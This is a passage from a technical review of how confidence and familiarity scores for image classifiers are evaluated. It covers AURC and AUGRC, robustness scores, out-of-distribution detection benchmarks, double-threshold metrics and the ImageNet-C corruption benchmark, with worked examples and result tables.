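At 80% coverage, seven of the eight accepted predictions are right, and no other confidence score could have done better. The network has only seven right answers to offer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this limit as a check to run before anyone compares confidence scores. A classifier with accuracy $p$ that answers a fraction $c$ of cases cannot have a selective accuracy above

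$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right).$$

The best of eight small language models tested on diagnosing very rare diseases ranked the right disease first in 4.6% of cases. Even if that model gave every right answer a higher confidence score than every wrong one, and answered only its most confident 10% of cases, it would be right at most 46% of the time, so a clinic that needs higher accuracy on that share of cases needs a different model.

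### Jaeger and colleagues' comparison

Jaeger and colleagues proposed AURC as the main measure for failure detection because it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order in which confidence ranks its answers. They were responding to three problems. First, four research fields (misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation) were trying to catch a classifier's failures, but each used its own metrics and seldom tested methods from the others. Second, most tests used either in-distribution data or unknown classes, and skipped the covariate shifts that cause many real errors. Third, OOD detection papers measured how well methods detected foreign images instead of the classifier's mistakes.

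The choice of metric can change which method ranks higher. ConfidNet is an add-on to a classifier that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages the softmax outputs of many runs. ConfidNet's developers reported that it had a higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues got the same result, but they also noticed that training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate. Monte Carlo dropout scored better on both datasets when they used AURC, which takes the classifier's accuracy into account.

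Their full comparison covered six datasets: the two CIFAR collections, house numbers, everyday photographs in 13 broad classes, pictures from wildlife cameras, and microscope slides of tissue. Besides in-distribution images, they tested on subgroups missing from the training data, on 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and on unknown classes. The scores ranged from the plain softmax confidence to methods that learn a separate confidence output, such as ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor. These are some of the results for small convolutional networks, as AURC multiplied by 1,000:

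| Confidence score | Wildlife | Wildlife, shifted | Tissue | Tissue, shifted | CIFAR-10, corrupted | House numbers plus unknown classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | 62.3 | 69.5 | 10.1 | 143 | 93.0 | 55.8 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout | 52.6 | 65.9 | 6.9 | 151 | 81.4 | 54.9 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 87.8 | 10.1 | 143 | 94.0 | 53.0 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5.0 | 132 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
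| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 88.8 | 4.1 | 218 | 88.8 | 53.1 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 100 | 33.8 | 282 | 97.5 | 57.7 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. Either plain softmax confidence or its dropout average was best or close to best on every kind of test except unknown classes, which the next section covers. The three learned methods struggled to beat these scores even on the datasets their developers had proposed them for.

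Plain softmax confidence was best overall, but the tissue slides are a sizeable exception. On the in-distribution slides, ConfidNet's AURC was half that of softmax confidence, and ConfidNet also did better on the shifted slides. Deep Gamblers beat ConfidNet on the in-distribution slides but did much worse on the shifted ones. ConfidNet is therefore worth trying for a tissue classifier, though on the wildlife pictures its AURC was more than twice that of softmax confidence.

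The team also tested a vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. It had a better AURC than the small networks on every dataset except the wildlife pictures, but only because it was more accurate. Its confidence was no better than theirs at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The transformer also revealed a rounding problem that can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store confidences as 32-bit numbers, which can't distinguish 0.999999999 from 1, so very confident predictions tie at exactly 1 and can't be ranked. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's failure AUROC was 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit ones. A new method could appear to beat softmax by nine points for this reason alone. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits, or dividing them by a temperature, before applying softmax.

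### The case against AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argued that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident errors. In the ten predictions above, the wrong answer with confidence 0.98 contributes 0.293 of the total AURC of 0.324, and the other two errors contribute 0.031 between them. That error counts in the selective risk at every threshold, and at the highest thresholds there are hardly any other predictions to dilute it.

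Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out the weights exactly. AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by

$$-\ln(1-G),$$

where $G$ is the share of predictions with confidence no higher than that of the error. The weights average 1 over all predictions. An error in the middle of the order has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. In AUGRC the weight is proportional to $G$ itself, so the second error counts only twice as much as the first.

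Because of these weights, a network can be worse on both accuracy and failure AUROC and still have a better AURC. In this table, network A is the one traced above. B and C also make ten predictions each, with their errors in other places:

| Network | Positions of the errors, most confident first | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
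| B | 5, 7, 8 | 70% | 0.667 | 0.166 | 0.115 |
| C | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.625 | 0.256 | 0.170 |

A and B have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but B's AURC is about half of A's. C also has a lower AURC than A, even though it makes more errors and separates them less well from correct predictions.

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that summarises all thresholds, and checked the common metrics against them:

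| Requirement | Metrics that fail it |
| --- | --- |
| It depends on both accuracy and the order of confidence | Failure AUROC |
| Improving either one, with the other fixed, improves the result | AURC, failure AUROC, Brier score, NLL |
| It judges the order by how far it is from the ideal order | AURC |
| It works with any confidence score, including ones that are not probabilities | Brier score, NLL |
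| It works with measures of error other than right or wrong | Failure AUROC, Brier score, NLL |

They designed AUGRC to meet all five. It has a simple interpretation. Pick an input at random, then pick another at random and use its confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the network gets the first input wrong and accepts the answer anyway. If the second input is also an error, each of the two is equally likely to have the higher confidence, which gives half the chance of drawing two errors. If the second input is a correct prediction, the first passes the threshold only when the pair is in the wrong order, and the chance of that is one minus the failure AUROC. Adding the two cases gives

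$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{failure AUROC})\times \text{acc}\times(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

When the network gained 100 easy errors, its accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and its failure AUROC improved from 0.80 to 0.90. AUGRC, which depends on both, got clearly worse, rising from 0.023 to 0.036.

The formula also shows how accuracy trades off against failure AUROC. A competing classifier with an accuracy of 0.85 and a failure AUROC of 0.80 has an AUGRC of 0.0368, slightly worse than 0.0360. Its AUGRC would be better if its failure AUROC were above about 0.806. Here, five more points of accuracy make up for a failure AUROC that is a little over nine points lower.

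When two systems have the same accuracy, AUGRC ranks them exactly as failure AUROC does, because only the failure AUROC term differs. This applies to the common case of comparing several confidence scores on one trained network. AUGRC is needed when the method also changes the predictions, as dropout and Deep Gamblers do.

### Does the choice of metric change the winners?

Traub and colleagues re-analysed the earlier benchmark with 13 confidence scores. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets when tested on in-distribution data. They repeated the rankings on 500 random resamples of each test set and found both sets of rankings stable. The resampling accounts for chance in the choice of test images but not in training, because they averaged over the few training runs (two for the everyday photographs) before ranking the methods.

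On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC than a score based on dropout, but a worse AURC. Just four of its 446 errors produced the peaks in its selective risk over the first quarter of the curve. The researchers inspected the most confident errors of both methods and found ambiguous or mislabelled images. AURC was therefore penalising the networks most heavily for images whose labels were doubtful. Under AUGRC, Deep Gamblers moved from eighth place to third.

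Some of the other changes in rank reflect tiny differences in AUGRC. On the everyday photographs, the dropout average of softmax fell from third place to seventh, but the methods in fourth to seventh place had AUGRCs between 0.00686 and 0.00689, a difference too small to matter in practice. The main conclusion of the earlier comparison still held: none of the 13 scores consistently beat the plain softmax confidence on AUGRC, and averaging over dropout improved on it in most settings.

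AURC's heavy weights have some merit. A clinic that planned to automate only its most confident 5% of cases would care a great deal about an error at the very top of the order, and that error would barely change AUGRC. Such a clinic does not need either area, though, because both summarize all thresholds. Once a use is known, Traub and colleagues advise reporting the selective risk at the chosen threshold, because that is the chance of error for a patient whose prediction the system has accepted. They suggest AUGRC for comparing methods in general, perhaps limited to the range of coverage that matters. Both areas, as used here, treat all errors as equally serious, a simplification that a later section drops.

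### Robustness scores for individual predictions

Most of the scores discussed so far try to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Researchers often divide that uncertainty into two parts. One comes from the data, since two lesions can look identical but have different diagnoses. The other comes from the model having learned the wrong probabilities. If this division worked in practice, scores for the model's part should do especially well on shifted data. Jaeger and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

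Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, think the model's part of the uncertainty is close to impossible to estimate, because nobody can tell from the training data how different the test data will be. They instead ask how wrong the model could be before its answer would change. This differs from adversarial robustness because the input stays fixed while the model's probabilities change.

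Their method was first built for classifiers that learn a joint probability for each combination of class and input features. Take the learned distribution, replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it with any other distribution whatever, and increase $\varepsilon$ until some replacement gives a different answer. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on the runner-up class with exactly these features. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the top two classes, the answer changes when $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta = \varepsilon$, so the robustness score is

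$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

This is the "global" version. A "local" version perturbs each component of the model separately, so the altered model keeps the same structure. The local version has no simple formula and requires a numerical search.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared both versions with six uncertainty scores on 14 tabular datasets. They used naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class, and generative forests, which are built from decision trees. They judged each score by accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, which equals one minus AURC and so gives the same heavy weight to confident errors.

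Local robustness was the best score on 6 of the 14 datasets for naive Bayes and on 7 for generative forests. With the training set cut to 50 examples and a fifth of its feature values corrupted, it was best on 9 of 14 for naive Bayes, the only classifier with reported results for this test on all the datasets. Global robustness was rarely competitive. The results fit the idea that robustness scores help most when the model is likely to be wrong, though an increase from 6 datasets to 9 is modest when there are only 14, all of them small.

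*Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), by the same pair, combines the two approaches because neither won everywhere. It ranks the predictions by uncertainty and by robustness, then takes a weighted average of each prediction's two ranks, with the weight fitted on the training data. The paper reports that the combination usually wins. In the 2026 comparison, that depends on counting ties as wins. For naive Bayes, combining uncertainty with local robustness beat both measures on 4 datasets, tied with the better one on 4 and did worse than it on 6. In every tie, the fitted weight was entirely on one measure. Combining uncertainty with the weaker global robustness score worked better, with 8 outright wins.

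The newest version, in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), allows other ways of perturbing the model. Across 11 datasets, its robustness scores performed similarly to the best uncertainty scores, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a winner. But with generative forests, simple scores taken directly from the class probabilities did surprisingly badly. Average accuracy was about 84% after rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions and about 81% after rejecting 90%, so the forests' most confident answers were no more accurate than the rest. With the robustness scores, accuracy at 90% rejection was over 90%. One uncertainty score did slightly better, at 92%, but it needs ten retrained copies of the classifier, while the robustness scores need none.

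None of this applies directly to a softmax network, which gives the probability of each class for an image but no probability for the image itself. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, removed that obstacle by measuring the change to the model in a different way. Their score needs only the two largest class probabilities:

$$r = \frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1}.$$

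For the lesion network, with 82.3% for naevus and 11.1% for melanoma, $r$ is 0.865. Substituting the softmax formula gives $r = 1-e^{-(z_1-z_2)}$, so ranking predictions by $r$ is the same as ranking them by the gap between the two largest logits. With two classes, this gives the same order as ordinary confidence, but with many classes the order can differ a lot. For example, a prediction with 40% confidence gets an $r$ of 0.90 if the second most likely class has 4%, while a prediction with 55% confidence gets 0.18 if the second has 45%.

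Jiang and colleagues found a case where the gap between the top two scores was a much better guide than the top score alone. They studied Exomiser, a program that ranks genes as the possible cause of a patient's disease. On very rare diseases, its top score gave no reliable way to choose which answers to trust. In the 10% of cases with the widest gap, the top-ranked gene was correct 29% of the time, compared with 13% overall. They attribute this to an amount that all of a patient's candidate genes can share in their scores. This amount doesn't indicate whether the top-ranked gene is correct, and subtracting the second-highest score removes it.

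An overconfident network will get high robustness scores for its mistakes too, so Lassance and De Bock recommend calibrating it first. Temperature scaling would make the values of $r$ more moderate, but it divides every logit gap by the same number, so it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged and cannot help $r$ pick out more errors. Lassance and De Bock tested $r$ on tree-based classifiers of tabular data, where accuracy rose as they rejected the predictions with the lowest $r$. They compared it with an earlier robustness score but not with the largest probability, the score it would have to beat on images.

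## Can a classifier recognise inputs from classes it was never taught?

A softmax classifier has no "none of these" option, so a clinic that wants a warning about unknown conditions also needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. The detector scores how familiar each input looks and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Most detectors are "post-hoc", meaning that they use the numbers inside a trained classifier without changing it.

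### Measuring detection

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of known-class and unknown-class inputs. Its AUROC works like failure AUROC. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher familiarity score to a randomly chosen known-class input than to a randomly chosen unknown-class one.

The other common measure, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95), describes performance at a single threshold, and papers define it in two opposite ways. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of known-class inputs pass, and reports the share of unknown-class inputs that also pass. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets it so that the detector catches 95% of unknown-class inputs, and reports the share of known-class inputs wrongly flagged.

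Lower is better under both definitions, but the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a detector scores 90% of unknown-class inputs below every known-class input, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as known-class inputs. Its AUROC is 0.95, and its FPR@95 is 9.5% by the survey's definition. Its FPR@95 is 50% by the other definition, because catching 95% of unknown-class inputs requires catching half of that 10%, which also flags half of the known-class inputs.

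### How the scores work

The simplest familiarity score is the largest softmax probability. Energy scores add something that softmax throws away, the overall size of the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy score for the lesion network's logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 is 4.2. Another photograph with logits of 1, −1, −2 and −2.5 would have the same softmax confidence, 82%, but an energy score of 1.2. The energy score therefore helps if the network tends to produce smaller logits for classes it was never taught. The largest logit alone works similarly.

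Feature-distance scores look one layer further back. The last-but-one layer of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the last layer calculates the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $h$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$d(h) = \min_{c}\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the training features vary around their class averages. When the features vary independently, a gap of 2 in one feature adds 1 to the distance if that feature's standard deviation is 2, and 16 if it is 0.5. Nearest-neighbour scores instead use the distance to the most similar training images.

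Some methods, such as ReAct and ASH, clip or prune the features before computing an energy score. In outlier exposure, developers instead train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it sees unrelated images.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Researchers used to choose their own test data for detection, which made their results hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (2022) and its successor by Zhang and colleagues provide shared test sets, along with validation images for tuning whose classes don't appear in the tests. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, and the far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images.

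ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort its test sets into "near" and "far" by meaning. They instead labelled a set "near" if detectors performed poorly on it, so the gap between near and far results on ImageNet is partly a result of the labelling.

These are some of their AUROCs, in percent, for a small network on CIFAR-10 and a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet:

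| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these methods on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. It beat plain softmax confidence by more than ten points on ImageNet's far sets but by only two on the near sets. The study's best result on near sets was 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image.

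The ranking also depends on the network. ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer and harder benchmark, tested 21 detectors on networks as large as DINOv3-7B and found that a Mahalanobis-type score was the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every network. The Mahalanobis-type scores it tested include newer variants than the plain version in the table. Methods that reshape the network's activations or weights, such as ASH, were the weakest group. No combination of network and detector had an FPR@95 below 64.4%.

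Results on OpenOOD's near sets have improved slowly. *Don't Replace, Complement* (November 2026) adds an extra signal to existing scores. It raised the best near AUROC to 81.1% on a 50-layer network where plain softmax confidence gets 76.0%, the same as in the table. That is three points above ASH's 2023 result on the standard network and one point below ASH with AugMix.

Some apparent failures come from faults in the test data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared 11 popular test sets with cleaned subsamples meant to leave out pictures that show a known class. Cleaning lowered the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%.

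Detectors can also flag inputs from known classes as unknown when the pictures look different from the training data, which matters more to a clinic that buys a new camera. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet pictures among the known-class inputs, and detectors flagged many of these pictures as unknown. The near AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and that of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

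### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes (see the first section). They conclude that improving the formula for the score cannot fully solve the problem. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features that identify a cat among airplanes and trucks fit a dog just as well.

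Uncertainty can also be high for a picture from a known class if the picture is hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is defensible and the network is unsure. Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well detectors could distinguish these photographs from unknown-class ones, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. When thresholds on softmax confidence, energy and similar scores were set to accept 95% of known-class inputs, they also accepted more than 60% of unknown-class inputs on average across 14 networks.

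They also tested whether the features contain enough information to separate known from unknown classes. They trained a linear classifier on the features of images from both groups, which no real detector could do, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. For the largest network they tried, the error on a near test set was still over 5%. Real detectors did much worse than this classifier, mainly because they had no way to identify which features mattered. Keeping only the most useful feature directions for a given test set improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by over ten points on average, but directions chosen for one test set gave worse results on others.

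Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of an advantage like the oracle's survives on a new kind of unknown input. They fitted detectors on half of an unknown-class dataset and tested them on the other half, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other datasets. These are the average AUROCs, in percent:

| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
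| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fitting on unknown classes | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Linear rule on the features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted rule did worse on new datasets than a score built without any examples of unknown classes. The oracle of Li, Lu and colleagues is a fit of the same kind, so much of the gap between it and real detectors is probably impossible to close when the unknown inputs can't be anticipated. Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images, as many papers do, did not inflate the results.

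An alternative is to model how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. Li, Lu and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this can fail. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the known inputs gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although nearly all inputs around −2 are known. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, detects unknown inputs better because it gives lower probabilities to inputs further to the right. Detection depends on how probable an input is among unknown inputs compared with known ones, and nobody has the unknown inputs in advance.

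Outlier exposure trains the classifier with added examples from outside its known classes. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of unknown inputs on most test sets but reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Zhang and colleagues found the same with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. A simple classifier using its features detected unknown classes better than a fully supervised network of the same size in every test. The critique therefore applies most strongly to networks trained only on a short list of classes, which would include the lesion network if its developers trained it from scratch.

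### A perfect detector can accept every mistake

Even a detector that recognised every unknown class could leave a clinic with many wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues object that the standard test rewards a detector for keeping known-class inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Take 100 known-class inputs, of which the classifier gets 90 right, and 50 unknown-class inputs:

| Order, from most to least familiar | AUROC | Unknown inputs accepted when 95% of known ones are | Wrong answers among the first 90 accepted |
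| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 known (right and wrong mixed at random), then 50 unknown | 1.00 | 0% | 9 on average |
| 90 right, then 50 unknown, then 10 wrong | 0.90 | 100% | 0 |

The second ordering is ideal for a clinic that only wants to avoid wrong answers, but it has the worst possible FPR@95 under the survey's definition.

Some researchers don't want detectors to flag misclassified inputs from known classes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) calculate one AUROC for separating unknown-class inputs from correctly classified known ones, and another for separating them from misclassified known ones. They argue that a good detector should do well on both, because its score should reflect a change in the data and not just whether the classifier is right.

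This disagreement is about what the detector is for. A hospital might want to distinguish a difficult melanoma, which needs a second opinion, from a condition missing from the training data, which may require the developers to collect new images. If the hospital would send both to the same doctor, Jaeger and colleagues' objection holds.

For tests on unknown classes, they suggest the compromise of leaving misclassified known-class inputs out of the evaluation, so that a detector's score doesn't depend on whether it keeps or rejects them. Softmax confidence is not always the best score to use on such tests. In the earlier table, the largest logit did slightly better on house numbers mixed with unknown classes.

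A score built to detect novelty can be poor at finding mistakes. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared scores on familiar images only. The failure AUROC was 0.923 for softmax confidence and 0.822 for the distance to the average features of the predicted class. Combining the distance with softmax confidence and a related score gave 0.881, which is lower than softmax confidence alone. Gogulapati's distance is cruder than Mahalanobis distance, and the result comes from a single training run.

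### Two scores and two thresholds

If one score is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs and another at spotting mistakes, a system could use both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates classifiers this way, accepting a prediction only if a familiarity score passes one threshold and a confidence score passes another. An accepted prediction counts as a success if the input belongs to a known class and the label is right, and as a failure otherwise.

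Suppose the test includes 100 known-class inputs. The system accepts 70 that it labels correctly, 8 that it labels wrongly and 10 from unknown classes. Precision, the share of accepted predictions that are right, is 70/88, or 0.795. Recall, the share of all known-class inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, is 70/100. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\times 70}{88+100} = \frac{140}{188} = 0.745$$

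DS-F1 ("double scoring" F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test data. It falls as unknown-class inputs become more common, even if the system doesn't change. With ten times as many unknown-class inputs and the same acceptance rate, the system would accept 100 of them, and its F1 would drop to 140/278, or 0.504. DS-F1 is therefore useful for comparing systems on the same test data, but it can't show whether near or far inputs are harder.

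DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. Coverage now counts only known-class inputs, so it is 78% in the example, while the risk includes both kinds of failure and is 18/88, or 20%. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage $u$ and averages over all coverages:

$$\text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min_{\text{pairs with coverage } u} \text{risk}\; du$$

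If a second pair also accepted 78 known-class inputs, but only 14 of its 83 accepted inputs were failures, DS-AURC would use the second pair's risk of 14/83, or 17%, and ignore the first pair.

### CutMix against ordinary training

Li, Sha and colleagues give an example where the usual metrics disagree. They trained one small network on CIFAR-100 with the standard cross-entropy loss and another with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate (77.8% against 77.3% on average) and better at detecting handwritten digits as unknown, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's own metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, both favoured standard training.

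That verdict relied on one familiarity score, which compares the softmax output with the typical output for each class, and their fuller results make it less clear. With the nearest-neighbour score, CutMix did better than standard training on the far test sets by both metrics, with a DS-F1 of 59.8 against 58.3 and a DS-AURC of 312 against 335 (lower is better). On the near sets, standard training did better with all nine familiarity scores. Although the metrics combine the two kinds of failure, which training method does better can still depend on the familiarity score the system uses.

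### Where a second score helps

Adding a familiarity score to softmax confidence helped more on far inputs than on near ones. These are DS-AURCs multiplied by 1,000, with the best familiarity score for each test:

| Test | Softmax confidence alone | With the best second score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, near | 202.4 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 367.6 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
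| ImageNet, far | 98.1 | 77.3 | 21% |

DS-F1 hardly moved on the near sets, where no second score raised it by more than about a quarter of a point.

Changing the training helped more. SURE+, the recipe that Li, Sha and colleagues propose, trains on blends of images with one another and with abstract patterns. It also looks for network weights that still work well after a small nudge, and averages the weights over the course of training. It simplifies an earlier recipe called SURE. In this table, softmax confidence is the only score, and the first number in each pair is for near inputs and the second for far ones:

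| Network and training | Accuracy | DS-F1 | DS-AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 77.3% | 67.4 / 57.0 | 202 / 368 |
| CIFAR-100, SURE | 80.6% | 68.1 / 53.1 | 199 / 393 |
| CIFAR-100, SURE+ | 81.7% | 70.7 / 61.4 | 173 / 314 |
| ImageNet, standard fine-tuning | 86.9% | 75.4 / 84.4 | 168 / 48 |
| ImageNet, SURE+ | 88.5% | 77.1 / 86.2 | 156 / 38 |

The ImageNet rows use DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a large pretrained transformer. Part of SURE+'s gain comes from higher accuracy, since each additional correct prediction can raise F1. But on CIFAR-100, SURE+'s AUROC for unknown classes also rose, from 80.8% to 82.1% on near inputs and from 79.3% to 83.0% on far ones.

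On ImageNet's near sets, a network trained with PixMix, which blends abstract patterns into training images, did better than SURE+. With a Mahalanobis score, it had the lowest DS-AURC of all, 140, while the best SURE+ result with any familiarity score was 145.

### What happens when the thresholds are fixed in advance

Li, Sha and colleagues prove that double scoring never does worse than single scoring on their metrics. The metrics involve a search for thresholds, so if the familiarity score is useless, the search can set its threshold so low that every input passes, and the result is the same as using the confidence score alone. The same guarantee would hold if the second score were random numbers, so the proof can't show that a particular familiarity score is useful. It also covers only thresholds chosen on the test data, with the right answers known.

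A clinic has to choose its thresholds beforehand. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 images as the unknown classes, then tested it with handwritten digits from MNIST as the unknown classes. The familiarity score was ReAct, and these are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| Thresholds chosen on | Softmax confidence only | ReAct only | Both |
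| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| The test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

When the thresholds were chosen on the validation data, using both scores was still best, by 1.1 points. But the result was 26.0, nearly six points below the DS-F1 of 31.9, so the metric overstated what the system would have achieved. The best confidence threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation data but 0.371 on the test data.

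A single confidence threshold that suited the digits scored 27.2, better than two poorly chosen thresholds. Choosing good thresholds mattered more here than adding a second score. It is also harder, because a clinic cannot collect examples of conditions it does not know it will see.

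## Which benchmarks test robustness, and what does each one measure?

Robustness benchmarks measure how many more mistakes a network makes when the test images change but the classes stay the same. A clinic that has just bought a new camera needs to know this. A detector for unknown conditions would be little help, because the right diagnosis is still on the network's list. Researchers build these benchmarks by damaging existing images with software, collecting pictures that differ from the training images, or searching for tiny changes that make the network fail.

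### Damaging images with software

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's validation images and applied 15 kinds of damage:

| Group | Corruptions |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise, impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
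| Blur | Poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, so there are 75 damaged versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with kinds of damage that were not in its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

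Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

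Suppose a network's error rates at the five fog levels are 30%, 36%, 45%, 52% and 67%, and AlexNet's are 55%, 63%, 74%, 78% and 80%. The sums are 230 and 350, and their ratio, 66%, is the network's corruption error for fog. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, and the mCE was 76.7%.

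A network can have a low mCE just because it makes few mistakes on any image. The relative mCE replaces each error rate with the increase over the network's own error rate on clean images:

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. ResNet-50 had a lower clean error rate (23.9% against 43.5%) and made fewer errors on every corruption, but it lost slightly more accuracy when images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed between the two.

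The two scores sometimes agree. DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output on to many later layers, had a clean error rate of 25.6%, higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4%) was lower and its relative mCE (92.8%) was much lower.

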